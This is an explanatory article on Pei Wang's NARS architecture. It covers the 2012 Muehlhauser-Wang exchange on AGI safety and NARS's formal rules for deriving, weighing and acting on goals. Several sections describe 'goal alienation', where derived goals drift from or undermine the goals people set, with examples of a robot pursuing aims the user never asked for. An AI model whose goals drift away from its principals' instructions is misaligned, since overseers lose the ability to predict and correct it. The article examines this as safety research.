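# Derived goals and goal alienation in the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS)

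## What NARS is and what its designer claimed about goals

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a design for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine meant to handle any kind of problem, including kinds its makers did not foresee. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has developed it since the early 1990s. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system can revise any of its beliefs. It reasons from experience and derives further goals of its own from the goals people give it.

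In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (April 2012), Wang draws a conclusion from this about every AGI, including his own. He wrote that because an AGI has to be adaptive, the goals it is actually working on "constantly change as a function of its experience", and that its initial goals influence the later ones but do not fully restrict them. If he is right, nobody can make such a machine safe just by choosing its initial goals well.

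### The exchange of April 2012

Wang's correspondent was Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. Both thought that AGI was likely within the century (Wang added that this depended on the definition), that it might threaten human existence, and that good results would take careful work. Wang thought Muehlhauser was plainly wrong to infer from this that the world should speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research so that the first superhuman AGI would be safe.

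Muehlhauser's advice drew on a programme that Eliezer Yudkowsky had named "Friendly AI". It aims to give a machine goals that match what people want before the machine improves itself beyond anyone's control. In the version Muehlhauser found most promising, the machine would learn human values and then extrapolate them to work out what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wish to be. The goals must last, whatever they are. Wang singled out this requirement later that year in his conference paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), where he quoted Yudkowsky's assumption that a true AI "might remain knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of self-modifications. Muehlhauser granted that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time and might even be incoherent, but he defended work on it because it might be the only way to a future worth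 having.

Wang objected that people do not agree on what the goals should be, and that a machine with the right goals can still do harm out of ignorance when it meets something new. Both objections would apply even if the machine's goals never changed, and Muehlhauser could accept most of what they imply. The claim peculiar to Wang is that the goals will change, because a system derives new goals through its beliefs, and its beliefs come from experience that no designer fully controls. He allowed that freezing the goals, knowledge and resources together might guarantee safety, but said the result would be an ordinary computer. He expected a friendly AI to come mainly from "proper education, not proper design".

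### Intelligence as adaptation under scarcity

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of intelligence. For the purposes of his argument, Muehlhauser defined it as the capacity to use resources efficiently to optimise the world according to one's preferences. Wang defines it as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He calls this insufficiency condition the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR), and Wang, Li and Hammer split it into three requirements in *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (2018).

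The system must be finite, meaning that its processor speed and storage stay constant however much work comes in. It must work in real time, meaning that a problem can arrive at any moment and a solution may lose its value while the system is still looking for it. It must also be open, accepting information and problems of any content in a format it can read. An ordinary sorting program fails the last two requirements because it accepts only one kind of problem and nothing new interrupts it halfway. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, fails the first as well, and Wang told Muehlhauser that AIXI is not intelligent by his definition.

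Under these conditions a system usually cannot consider every possibility, so it considers a few that it judges, from experience, to be important and relevant. It also has to forget things and act on conclusions that it may later withdraw. Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, calls the resulting standard "relative rationality", under which a conclusion is valid if it is the best the system could reach with the knowledge and time it had, even if it turns out to be false. The system's knowledge remains insufficient even after it has found an answer, since new evidence or more processing time could still change that answer.

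Wang builds his definition of intelligence around a restriction because he thinks people show their intelligence when they face a problem for which they have no method. He considers the restriction under which a mind solves problems more informative than the list of problems it can solve. The idea is as old as the project, and his dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995), already defines intelligence this way. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defends the choice by four tests that a working definition should pass: it should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, praises the definition but suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

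Wang's claim about goals depends on his definition of intelligence. If someone built a highly capable machine whose goals never changed, it might not count as intelligent under his definition. It then could not refute him, but he would be right only by definition. Muehlhauser saw this problem and offered to replace the word "intelligence" with "instrumental rationality", meaning the ability to achieve one's goals. Nothing of interest is lost by dropping the word, because every physical computer has limited memory and speed, and any machine operating in the world will meet things its makers did not foresee. What happens to such a machine's goals over time is a question of fact, whatever we call the machine.

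### Beliefs and the evidence for them

NARS stores its knowledge as statements in a formal language called Narsese. The simplest statements link two terms. For example, "robin → bird" means roughly that a robin is a kind of bird. Other statements link events, such as "if someone presses the button, the door opens". Some events are operations, which the system can carry out directly by running code.

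A statement can enter the system as a judgment (something to believe), as a question, or as a goal (something to make true). A judgment carries a truth-value, a pair of numbers that record the evidence the system has for it. Write $w^+$ for the amount of positive evidence and $w$ for all the evidence, positive and negative. Then

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}.$$

The first number, $f$, is the frequency, the share of the evidence that supports the statement. The second, $c$, is the confidence, which depends only on the amount of evidence. It is the current evidence as a share of the total after a further constant amount $k$, usually 1, has arrived. When confidence is high, the next observation can therefore change the frequency only a little.

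Suppose the system has observed ten presses of the button, eight of which opened the door. The frequency is 8/10 = 0.8 and the confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. Two more presses then open the door once. The system pools the old and new evidence, a step called revision, and gets a frequency of 9/12 = 0.75 and a confidence of 12/13, or about 0.92. The system is now less inclined to expect the door to open, but slightly more confident in its estimate. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it, which is the formal sense in which NARS has no axioms.

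In practice the system seldom counts cases like this. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, compares the evidence formula to the definition of a physical unit, because it fixes what the numbers mean while the values themselves come from input or inference. New input usually defaults to a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, which by the formula amounts to nine pieces of evidence, all favourable.

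In NARS, the uncertainty of a conclusion depends on the uncertainty of its premises. From "a robin is a bird" and "a bird is an animal", the system can deduce that a robin is an animal. The deduction rule multiplies the two frequencies to get the new frequency, and multiplies both frequencies and both confidences to get the new confidence. Two default inputs therefore give a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Brady (2026), in *DriftScript*, reports the same values from a running NARS engine. Generalising from instances gives much weaker conclusions. With $k = 1$, a single inductive step can never yield a confidence above one half, as Wang and colleagues note, so the system has to pool the results of many such steps to reach a confident generalisation.

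### The working cycle

In NARS, a task is a judgment to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. The system files its tasks and beliefs under concepts, one for each term, so that everything about robins is reachable from the concept "robin". In each cycle of its operation, it picks a concept, then a task and then a belief within that concept. It applies whatever inference rules fit the pair to derive new tasks. Finally, it adjusts the standing of the items it just used and puts some of the new tasks into the concepts where they belong.

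NARS picks items at random, favoring those with higher priority, so they get more processing time. Priority is a number attached to every concept, task and belief. It combines factors such as the item's quality, past usefulness and relevance to the current situation, but it doesn't measure whether a belief is true. Each container has a fixed capacity, and when a full one receives a new item, NARS removes the item with the lowest priority.

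Suppose a user asks whether a robin is an animal. In one cycle the system may pick the concept "robin", then this question, then the belief that a robin is a bird, and derive the new question of whether a bird is an animal. Some cycles later it may pick that question along with a belief that answers it. But in the first cycle it could just as easily have picked a belief about the colour of robins, and made no progress on the original question. Tasks share the processor and advance at different speeds, and Wang and colleagues say that the course of any one task is usually neither predictable nor accurately repeatable.

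Goals go through the same cycle. NARS derives new goals by combining existing goals with beliefs, and which beliefs it uses depends on its experience and on what is active in its memory at the time. It cannot change its inference rules or control routine. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang says that experience determines what the system becomes, within the possibilities set by its design.

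### Where a goal comes from and what it is for

Wang sorts goals by origin. An input goal, which he also calls an original goal, comes from outside the system. The system produces a derived goal itself by combining an existing goal, called the parent, with a belief. If a user gives NARS the goal that the door be open, and NARS believes that pressing the button tends to open it, then NARS can derive the goal of pressing the button. *A General Theory of Intelligence* applies the same division to people and animals, whose innate drives are their original goals and whose other motives are all derivative. A system can hardly do without derived goals, because no single action achieves a goal like "survive" or "serve people".

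Muehlhauser distinguished final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants for what they lead to. He agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but he expected an advanced system to have good reasons to preserve its final goals.

Wang's claim that goals change with experience is significant only because he denies that derived goals always remain means to the goals they came from. If they did, input goals would be final, derived goals would be instrumental, and the claim would be true of a chess program, which changes its intermediate aims at every move but never stops trying to win. Wang told Muehlhauser that derived goals need not be logical implications of the initial goals, and that it is a mistake to assume the initial goals will always dominate the system's decisions. In the extreme case, which he calls goal alienation,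 a goal that began as a means becomes an end and may even interfere with the goal it came from.

Wang does not regard this as a malfunction. *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* argues that human nature grew out of animal nature and then departed from it, and that few people wish to reverse the change. The comparison makes the idea less outlandish, but it offers little reassurance to the people who gave the system its original goals. The two men left the matter there, with Wang writing on 20 April that they had made their beliefs clear and that neither was likely to convince the other for the moment.

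### Where the project stands

Wang has not softened the claim since. His undated AGI course notes, under the heading *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, still list goal alienation as something that AIKR makes inevitable. The logic is in active use. In September 2025, World Scientific published a second edition of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, expanded from lecture notes into a 360-page textbook. An open-source implementation, OpenNARS, follows the research. The publication list *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* includes applied work that uses NARS alongside other techniques, including a driver collision warning project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and anomaly detection for smart cities with Cisco.

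The treatment of goals is less settled than the rest. In July 2026, Xu, of Temple University, pointed out that the theory had never specified how to represent the wish to avoid something, and that existing implementations may lack a good justification for the formulas they use to calculate the strength of a derived goal. The behaviour demonstrated is also modest. In one of Brady's examples, the system twice observes that grabbing, after it has seen food, is followed by having food. It then receives the goal of having food, and it grabs. The episode takes forty cycles. Xu checks his proposal on four minimal cases. The two papers do not show what goals a NARS would have after years of experience, and they were not meant to.

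Wang's claim therefore has to be judged mostly on the design of NARS and the argument from scarcity behind it. Two questions are how a goal adopted as a means becomes independent of its parent goal inside the system, and whether a system under the same limits could be built to keep a top-level goal in control. A third, which divided the two men in 2012, is whether people would be any safer with a machine whose goals change, or only less able to predict what it will do.

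## How NARS represents a goal and derives new ones

In NARS, wanting something means holding a belief about what it leads to. Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, define the desire-value of a statement $S$ as the truth-value of the statement $S \Rightarrow D$ ("if $S$, then $D$"), where $D$ is the desired state, in which the system has achieved all its goals. For example, if a user gives a robot that runs NARS the goal of being charged, the robot believes, with a certain frequency and confidence, that being charged leads to $D$. Saying that the robot "wants" to be charged is shorthand for this belief, and the definition does not require the robot to feel anything.

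A statement can have a truth-value and a desire-value at the same time, and the two can differ widely. When the battery is flat, "the robot is charged" might have a truth-value of (0.0, 0.9), since all the evidence counts against it, and a desire-value of (1.0, 0.9). Priority is separate from both, so a goal with a high desire-value can still get little processing time if its priority has decayed.

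### A desired state with no content

Wang and Hammer call $D$ "virtual" because nobody writes out what it contains and the system does not store it. It exists only in the designers' account of the system, where they use it to treat every calculation about desires as a calculation about beliefs. Xu adds the formal condition that nothing follows from $D$ except $D$ itself, so all the system can work out about $D$ is what leads to it.

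$D$ cannot serve as a top-level goal, though it may look like one, because it only summarizes the system's current goals. If those goals drift away from what the user first asked for, $D$ drifts with them, so the system cannot use it to return to the original request.

Wang and Hammer point out that the content of $D$ does not affect a calculation as long as it is the same in the premise and the conclusion. But the goals that $D$ sums up change over time. A robot might work out in March that it wants a clear corridor, then use the stored desire-value in June to derive something else, when its other goals are different. The premise is still about what the robot wanted in March. Wang and Hammer do not discuss this case. It probably does little harm over short periods, but over long ones an old desire could keep producing new goals when the robot no longer has the goals that gave rise to it.

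### Wanting as a matter of evidence

Wang and Hammer explain the two numbers in a desire-value with an idealised case. Each consequence the system expects from an event counts as a piece of evidence, positive if it is good for the system's goals and negative if it is bad. If the robot knows of ten consequences of docking and eight are good, its desire to dock is (0.8, 0.91).

NARS does not draw up such lists, and it cannot collect this evidence through observation because $D$ is not an observable event. It usually gets a desire-value from a user or infers one from an existing goal.

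The user supplies the numbers for an input goal. If the user leaves them out, the usual default of (1.0, 0.9) applies to goals too, as Wang and colleagues note, so an instruction has the weight of nine pieces of evidence. Later evidence can outweigh it. *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) specifies that the confidence of a desire-value must be below 1, so a user cannot enter a goal that is beyond revision. A goal entered with a confidence of 0.999 would have the weight of 999 pieces of evidence, which would be very hard to outweigh, though still possible in principle.

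NARS can also acquire likes and dislikes by association. It keeps a running measure of its satisfaction, which is high when events turn out close to its goals. If an object is often present when satisfaction is high, the system comes to "like" it, meaning that the object's concept gains a favourable desire-value. According to *Goal and Operation*, a set of Wang's lecture notes, this adjustment happens each time the concept becomes active. A robot might come to like the room where it usually charges, even if the room doesn't help it charge. Wang and colleagues say that concepts with strongly positive or negative desire-values receive more processing, so such an association can affect which goals the robot works on.

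### No utility function

Decision theory, the usual formal account of choice, starts from a list of available actions. It assigns a probability to each state of the world that an action might bring about, and it assigns each state a number called its utility. The rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility. Reinforcement learning replaces the utilities with rewards and adds them up over time.

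Wang and Hammer reject this account for AGI, even as an ideal to approximate. A general-purpose system seldom has a complete list of actions, because much of deciding is thinking of something to do. Its goals conflict and change, so nobody can define in advance how good every future state will be. It may also have to respond before any fixed procedure could find the best action.

NARS attaches desire-values to statements instead of states. A state is a complete description of a situation, and in a changing world the same state may never occur twice. A statement such as "The robot is docked" describes one aspect of a situation and can be true many times, so the robot can learn what tends to follow from it. The robot constructs the overall desirability of docking over time, judging it against the goals it is currently considering and adjusting the result as it considers others.

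These judgments need not be consistent. Wang and Hammer say that the system's beliefs may conflict with each other, because it evaluates each one on the evidence it has for that statement. Desire-values are a special kind of truth-value, so the same must hold for them. A robot could want to dock and want the doorway clear without having noticed that the dock is in the doorway. An observer who wrote down a utility function for this robot would have to rewrite it as soon as the robot noticed the conflict.

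Wang and Hammer say that NARS picks the same action as the traditional model in simple cases, where the system knows all the possible actions and can take only one, because evidence for one action then counts as evidence against the others. Their argument is about open-ended situations. They also use it to support Wang's doubts about a beneficial "super goal", since a system with limited knowledge and resources cannot always check its decisions against one. This is a reason to expect some decisions to go unchecked, but it doesn't show that the system could never check the ones that matter most.

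### From a goal to a means

If the robot wants to be charged and believes that docking leads to charging, it comes to want to dock. This inference runs from a result back to a condition. It would be a fallacy if it were about facts, because a charged robot might have had its battery swapped instead of docking.

The definition of desire turns the step into an ordinary deduction. Let $A$ be docking and $C$ charging. Wanting $C$ is the belief that $C \Rightarrow D$, so the robot can reason

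$$A \Rightarrow C, \quad C \Rightarrow D \quad \vdash \quad A \Rightarrow D,$$

where $\vdash$ means "from these premises, derive". The conclusion, that docking leads to $D$, is by definition a desire to dock.

Hahm, Xu and Wang state the rule in a general form. NARS derives a new goal $G'$ from an existing goal $G$ and a belief $B$ exactly when $G'$, once achieved, would together with $B$ yield $G$:

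$$\{G, B\} \vdash_b G' \iff \{J_{G'}, B\} \vdash_f J_G.$$

The subscripts mark backward and forward inference, and $J_G$ is the judgment that $G$ has come true. Docking passes the test because "the robot has docked" and "docking leads to charging" together yield "the robot is charging". The rule lets the designers use their inference rules for planning as well as prediction.

When NARS takes up a goal desirable enough to pursue, it first checks whether the goal is already true. If so, it moves on. If the goal is an operation, such as driving forward, NARS executes it. Otherwise, it looks for beliefs that connect the goal to something else and derives further goals from them. The derived goals vary because the selected beliefs vary. *The self-organization of goals*, a section of Wang's online book, contrasts this with a conventional program, which usually follows the same routine each time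 it performs a given task.

Many of these beliefs include a condition as well as an action. In one of Xu's test cases, the system learns that pressing a button while a light is on brings food, a belief with illustrative values of (1.0, 0.99). Given the goal of food at (1.0, 0.9), the system uses this belief to derive the goal of the whole sequence, light and then press, at (1.0, 0.89). It then sees the light, derives the goal of pressing at (1.0, 0.80), and presses. If the light had been off, a NARS could have made the light a goal, because in Wang and Hammer's account the system derives the condition as a goal first, and the operation once the condition holds. The system may therefore try to turn on the light even though the user asked only for food.

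### Why desire weakens along a chain

The deduction formula for beliefs also gives the strength of a derived goal. If the parent goal has the desire-value $(f_1, c_1)$ and the belief has the truth-value $(f_2, c_2)$, the derived goal gets

$$f = f_1 f_2, \qquad c = f_1 f_2 c_1 c_2.$$

The robot's goal of being charged is an input goal with a desire-value of (1.0, 0.9). It believes that docking leads to charging, with a truth-value of (0.9, 0.9). The goal of docking therefore gets a frequency of 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Boxes block the way to the dock, and the robot believes, at (0.8, 0.9), that clearing the corridor leads to docking. The robot applies the formula again, with docking as the parent goal. The last column of the table shows each confidence converted back into an amount of evidence, with $k = 1$.

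| Goal | Belief used | Frequency | Confidence | Pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be charged | none (input goal) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Dock | docking leads to charging (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.729 | 2.7 |
| Clear the corridor | clearing leads to docking (0.8, 0.9) | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.9 |

The frequency falls because clearing the corridor does not always lead to docking, and docking does not always lead to charging.

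Confidence falls faster, partly because the robot is not certain of either premise. The formula also includes the two frequencies, because a failed link leaves the robot without evidence about the end of the chain. If it clears the corridor and then does not dock, its belief about docking does not help it predict whether it will be charged. After two steps, an instruction that started with the weight of nine pieces of evidence gives the derived goal the weight of less than one.

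None of the four numbers exceeds 1, so a single derivation cannot make a derived goal stronger than its parent. If the robot comes to want a clear corridor more than it wants to be charged, either something else, such as other goals that a clear corridor serves, has strengthened the derived goal, or the desire to be charged has weakened.

The calculation also includes only one effect of clearing the corridor, which is that it helps the robot to dock. It leaves out, for example, that the boxes may belong to someone who wants them there. Wang and Hammer acknowledge that the system usually derives a goal as a means to one end, without considering its effect on other goals, so the derived goals may conflict even when the input goals do not.

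### An unsettled formula

The robot's numbers depend on a formula that the NARS literature has not fully settled. Xu reports that Wang's book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* defines desire-value but does not specify how to calculate it for particular goal rules, so programmers have had to choose a method. *Class TruthFunctions*, the documentation of an early Java implementation, lists four functions designed specifically for desire-values, each with the note "To be refined".

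According to Xu, some earlier practice used the same frequency, $f_1 f_2$, but a confidence of $c_1 c_2$. The robot's goal of docking would then have a confidence of 0.81 and the goal of clearing the corridor 0.729. The second goal would have the weight of 2.7 pieces of evidence, three times the earlier figure, so goals derived through several steps would influence the system more.

The two formulas differ more sharply when an action does not work. Suppose the robot has sounded its horn nine times and never been charged as a result, so it believes "sounding the horn leads to charging" at (0.0, 0.9). The deduction formula gives the goal of sounding the horn a confidence of zero, meaning the robot has no evidence for or against that goal. The older formula gives (0.0, 0.81), a fairly confident judgment that sounding the horn is undesirable. The deduction formula seems right here, since an action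 that fails to serve one goal may still be harmless or serve another.

Xu proposes that the designer choose the formula by rewriting the goal as an implication with $D$ at the end, finding the forward rule that fits, and copying that rule's formula. This principle also covers less obvious cases. Suppose the system wants two things to hold together and one of them already does, so it derives the goal of achieving the other. Under Xu's principle, the formula again comes from deduction, although the forward rule that joins two statements into one might seem the natural source.

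The definition of desire gives good reason for the principle. However, Xu's test cases do not show which of the two formulas is better, because every frequency in his worked derivations is 1.0, and both formulas give the same answer at that value.

### Goals that are educated guesses

The robot could have formed its beliefs about docks in several ways, some much less reliable than others. By induction, it might generalise from one occasion when it drove onto a mat and began to charge. By abduction, it might reason that the object in the hall may be a dock because it has a green light, as docks do. By analogy, it might expect an unfamiliar dock to work because it resembles the old one. NARS can use all these kinds of belief to derive goals, and Hahm, Xu and Wang describe the resulting goals as educated guesses.

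Wang and colleagues give an example from OpenNARS. The system receives the input that Michael sells a car, then that he gets rich. From this one case it forms the general belief that whoever sells a car then gets rich, at (1.00, 0.31). When it receives the goal of being rich itself, it derives the goal of selling a car, at (1.00, 0.28). The derived goal's confidence is the product of 0.31 and the default confidence of 0.9.

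Wang and colleagues admit that the system has treated one event following another as evidence that the first caused the second, which often leads to mistakes. Their remedy is to give the system more experience. When it learns of people who sold their cars and stayed poor, the belief weakens and can give less support to new goals.

The low confidence offers some protection in the meantime. A belief from a single inductive or abductive step has a confidence of at most 0.5, so combining it with a default input goal gives a derived goal a confidence of at most 0.45. Hahm, Xu and Wang say that the system usually has to derive a goal many times before the desire is strong enough to act on, but that nothing guarantees a derived goal is useful to its parent. It may be irrelevant or even get in the way, as it would if clearing the corridor used up the last of the battery.

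Some new goals do not come from a parent goal. Wang and colleagues describe an operation that lets a judgment trigger a goal. For example, the information that it is cold can produce the goal of closing the window. Wang and Hammer mention that the system can also derive a question from an important belief it holds with low confidence, and then a goal from that question, which they see as a source of curiosity and exploration. A user therefore could not always trace a goal back to an original instruction, even with a perfect record of the system's reasoning.

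### The obstacle demonstration

Hahm, Xu and Wang illustrate goal derivation with a NARS that has to cross a course. They gave it one goal, to touch the finish line, and some background knowledge, including that it could jump over obstacles. When an obstacle blocked its way, the system derived the goal of jumping over it, did so, and continued towards the finish line.

Nobody had entered jumping as a goal. The system derived it when the obstacle appeared, by combining its existing goal with a belief and the current situation, without a plan prepared in advance. The example shows backward derivation producing useful behaviour at the right moment. It is a small test, because the system already had the crucial knowledge. The paper offers it as an illustration and reports no success rate or measured comparison with another system.

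Other designs also derive goals that nobody entered. Hahm, Xu and Wang describe two earlier programs that form new goals when something unexpected happens. One of them, ARTUE, was escorting an ally in a strategy simulation and formed the goal of fortifying the area when an enemy appeared. The other, MIDCA, was building houses out of blocks while a hidden arsonist set the blocks on fire, and it formed the goals of investigating the fires and catching the arsonist. These new goals were less closely related to the programs' original tasks than the goal of jumping is to the goal of reaching a finish line.

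Hahm, Xu and Wang consider NARS more distinctive in how it treats a goal after deriving it, but the obstacle course does not test this. The jump served the goal it was derived from, and the paper does not report whether the system still had the goal of jumping after it passed the obstacle.

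## How NARS chooses between conflicting goals, and where its rules fail

NARS files derived judgments and questions for further processing, but it first uses a derived goal to adjust the desire-value of the event in question. It does not act on the goal immediately because, as Wang explains in *The self-organization of goals*, it would be terrible if the system acted on one goal and then found that the action had ruined a more important one. A robot that has just derived the goal of docking therefore combines this desire with whatever other reasons it has found for or against docking, and drives to the dock only if the result is strong enough.

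### Adding up the reasons

Each concept in memory has a table of desires alongside its table of beliefs. NARS merges a new goal into the desire table by revision, the same rule it uses to pool old and new evidence about a belief. With $k = 1$, it converts each confidence $c$ into an amount of evidence, $w = c/(1-c)$, adds the amounts, and converts the total back into a confidence.

The robot derived the goal of docking from its goal of being charged, with a desire-value of (0.9, 0.729), which has the weight of 2.7 pieces of evidence. Suppose the user has also asked it to upload its maps, and the robot believes, at (0.9, 0.9), that docking leads to uploading because the dock has a data cable. It then derives the docking goal again, with the same values. Together the two derivations have the weight of 5.4 pieces of evidence, which raises the confidence to 5.4/6.4, or about 0.84. The frequency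 stays at 0.9.

Wang's course notes *Inference Rules* describe revision as a form of average, so the frequency does not rise. A second reason for docking makes the robot more confident that docking is desirable to degree 0.9, but doesn't make docking more desirable.

Revision is valid only if the two bodies of evidence are separate. Otherwise the robot could derive docking from the charging goal a hundred times and become almost certain that it should dock, without having learned anything new. To check for overlap, NARS gives each conclusion a stamp, which lists the serial numbers of the inputs it came from, and merges two desires only if their stamps share no number. But stamps have a maximum length, and NARS drops any serial numbers that don't fit. According to Wang's *NAL Specification* (2010), the check can therefore miss an overlap when a conclusion comes from many inputs, which is unavoidable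 for a system with limited resources. NARS may then count the same instruction twice when it merges desires.

### From desire to action

To decide whether to act, NARS reduces the two numbers of a desire-value to one, called the expectation:

$$e = c\,(f - 0.5) + 0.5.$$

With no evidence, the expectation is 0.5, and it moves towards the frequency as confidence grows. NARS uses the same formula to choose between beliefs, and Wang's course notes include a puzzle that illustrates it. One candidate answer has been right in 19 of 20 trials, and another has been right every time but in only $n$ trials. With $k = 1$, the first has an expectation of 0.929. The second has the same expectation at $n = 6$ and a higher one from $n = 7$.

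The system pursues a goal only if the goal's expectation exceeds a threshold. In *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, Hahm, Xu and Wang describe the threshold as a "personality parameter" that represents how cautious the system is. Suppose the robot's designer sets the threshold at 0.8. After the first derivation, the expectation of docking is 0.729 × 0.4 + 0.5, or about 0.79, and the robot stays where it is. After the second derivation, the expectation is about 0.84, and the robot docks.

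However many derivations the robot adds, the expectation can never exceed their average frequency. Its goal of clearing the corridor had a desire-value of (0.72, 0.47), which gives an expectation of 0.60. More derivations of the same kind could bring that close to 0.72. If the threshold for acting were 0.7, the robot would need twelve independent derivations before it moved a box. If the threshold were 0.8, no number of these derivations would be enough, and the robot would need a more reliable reason, such as a goal that a clear corridor almost always serves.

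A NARS with a threshold does nothing unless it has a sufficiently strong desire. Xu contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which the agent takes the action with the highest expected return even if every expected return is negative. The designer can include inaction among the agent's options, but the agent then chooses it only if it has the highest expected return.

Wang's *NAL Specification* also required a goal to be plausible, meaning that the system has evidence of some way to achieve it. Its rule combines expected desirability $d$ and expected plausibility $p$ as $p(d - 0.5) + 0.5$. If the plausibility of docking were 0.9, the result would be 0.80, barely over the threshold. If the boxes in the corridor lowered it to 0.6, the result would be 0.70 and the robot would not try to dock. Hahm, Xu and Wang's rule uses desirability alone, although *Problem Solving and Decision Making*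 still includes a check on plausibility.

Implementations also differ in how many actions they allow. In Wang and Hammer's account, the system decides separately whether to pursue each possible means, so it may pursue none, one or several. Hammer and Lofthouse, in *‘OpenNARS for Applications’* (2020), describe a more selective version built for practical use. When a goal arrives, the program looks up the operations that have led to it in similar circumstances and executes only the one with the highest expectation, provided it passes the threshold. If none passes, the program derives the missing circumstances as new goals. A robot that could either dock or call for a battery swap might do both under the first scheme but at most one under the second.

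### When goals conflict

Wang and Hammer also use revision to settle conflicts. If one goal supports an action and another requires the system not to take it, the system derives a high desire-value for the action from the first and a low one from the second, then merges the two. Whether it acts depends on the merged value.

Suppose the robot's dock beeps loudly and the user has asked for quiet. The robot derives the goal of not docking, at (0.9, 0.729). According to Xu, existing practice converts this into a desire-value for docking by swapping the positive and negative evidence, which gives (0.1, 0.729). The robot merges this with its two reasons for docking:

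| Reasons considered | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Charging and uploading | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Charging, uploading and quiet | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The third reason raises the confidence but lowers the expectation. The robot now has more evidence about docking, but the evidence shows that docking is only mildly desirable, so the robot stays where it is.

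The outcome depends on the order in which the robot considers its goals. If it processes charging and uploading first, it passes the threshold and sets off before considering the noise. Wang acknowledges that the system may still discover unexpected consequences of its actions. He claims only that weighing desires first is much better than pursuing every derived goal.

### The car and the pedestrian

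Hahm, Xu and Wang illustrate a conflict with a car controlled by NARS. The car can drive forward and brake, and has some simple background knowledge. It receives two goals, to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians. The goals are compatible on an empty road, but they conflict when a pedestrian appears in front of the car.

The system can now derive two more goals from the second goal. It derives the goal of braking because braking will help it avoid hitting the pedestrian, and the goal of not driving because driving on would cause a collision. Hahm, Xu and Wang give both derived goals an example value of (1.0, 0.9).

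With these values, braking has an expectation of 0.95, above a threshold of 0.8. If the user entered "drive forward" at the default strength, the car has nine pieces of evidence in favour of driving and nine against. The frequency and expectation of driving both fall to 0.5. The car brakes and stops driving.

The goal of not driving cancels the goal of driving because the two have equal weight, and the car does not treat the pedestrian's safety as a special kind of goal. If five independent goals, each with the weight of nine pieces of evidence, favoured driving, the expectation for driving would be 0.83, which is above the threshold. The expectation for braking would still be 0.95, so the car would have sufficient reason to do both. Wang and Hammer's treatment of mutually exclusive actions would apply if the system knew it could not do both. A designer could also enter the goal about pedestrians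 with a much higher confidence. Hahm, Xu and Wang do not explore these variations, and they offer the car as an illustration without reporting a number of trials.

### Xu's paradox

The car's second goal is to avoid hitting pedestrians, which its designers express by negating the event. The system has the goal "not hit pedestrians", just as it might have the goal "door open". Hahm, Xu and Wang consider positive and negative forms interchangeable in simple cases. They say that a user can ask for a door to be "open" or "not closed", and the system will look for ways to open it either way. They prefer the positive form only because its syntax is simpler.

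In July 2026, Xu, who had co-written that paper, published an example in which the negated form leads to absurd behaviour. A system can press a button and can see whether a light is on. It believes that pressing the button while the light is on leads to hurt, at (0.7, 0.99), and that pressing the button in general leads to no hurt, at (0.9, 0.99). These beliefs are consistent, since both would be accurate if, for example, the light were on for one press in seven and pressing never hurt at other times. The system's designer wants it to avoid being hurt, so gives it the goal "not hurt", at (1.0, 0.99).

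A sensible agent would not press the button while the light is on, and would have no reason to press it when the light is off. But the system has the goal "not hurt" and a belief that pressing leads to "not hurt", so it derives the goal of pressing. The deduction formula gives the derived goal a desire-value of (0.9, 0.88), and so an expectation of 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the system presses the button when the light is off, which is pointless but harmless.

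When the light comes on, the first belief gives the system a reason not to press, with a desire-value of (0.7, 0.69) and an expectation of only 0.64. The reason for pressing still applies and is stronger, so the system may press the button to avoid being hurt, even though it believes that pressing now has a 70% chance of hurting it.

Xu writes only that the system "may" press, and whether it does depends on how an implementation handles the conflict. Both desires come from the same goal, so their stamps overlap and NARS should not merge them. If they stay separate and the stronger one prevails, the system presses. If an implementation merged them anyway, pressing would have an expectation of about 0.74, so the system would press with a threshold of 0.7 but not with one of 0.8.

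One possible repair is to make the system prefer its more specific belief, so that when the light is on it ignores what usually happens. That would stop it from pressing then, but it would still press for no reason the rest of the time.

NARS also checks whether a goal is already true before it looks for ways to achieve it, but this possible defence may fail when the system has no evidence that it is unhurt. NARS treats what it has not observed as unknown, not false. As Xu explains, it usually records that something did not happen only after it expected the event and the expectation failed. A system that sits beside the button and expects nothing in particular may therefore lack the evidence it needs to recognise that its goal is already satisfied.

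The same thing could happen to the car. A car that drives forward usually does not hit anyone. If the car learned this from its ordinary trips, the goal "not hit pedestrians" would give it a reason to drive.

The paradox can occur without goal drift. The system still has exactly the goal its designer gave it, its beliefs are accurate, and it decides in a single step to press. The fault lies in the rules for avoidance, so keeping the system's goals fixed would not remove it.

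### Pursuing an absence and avoiding an event

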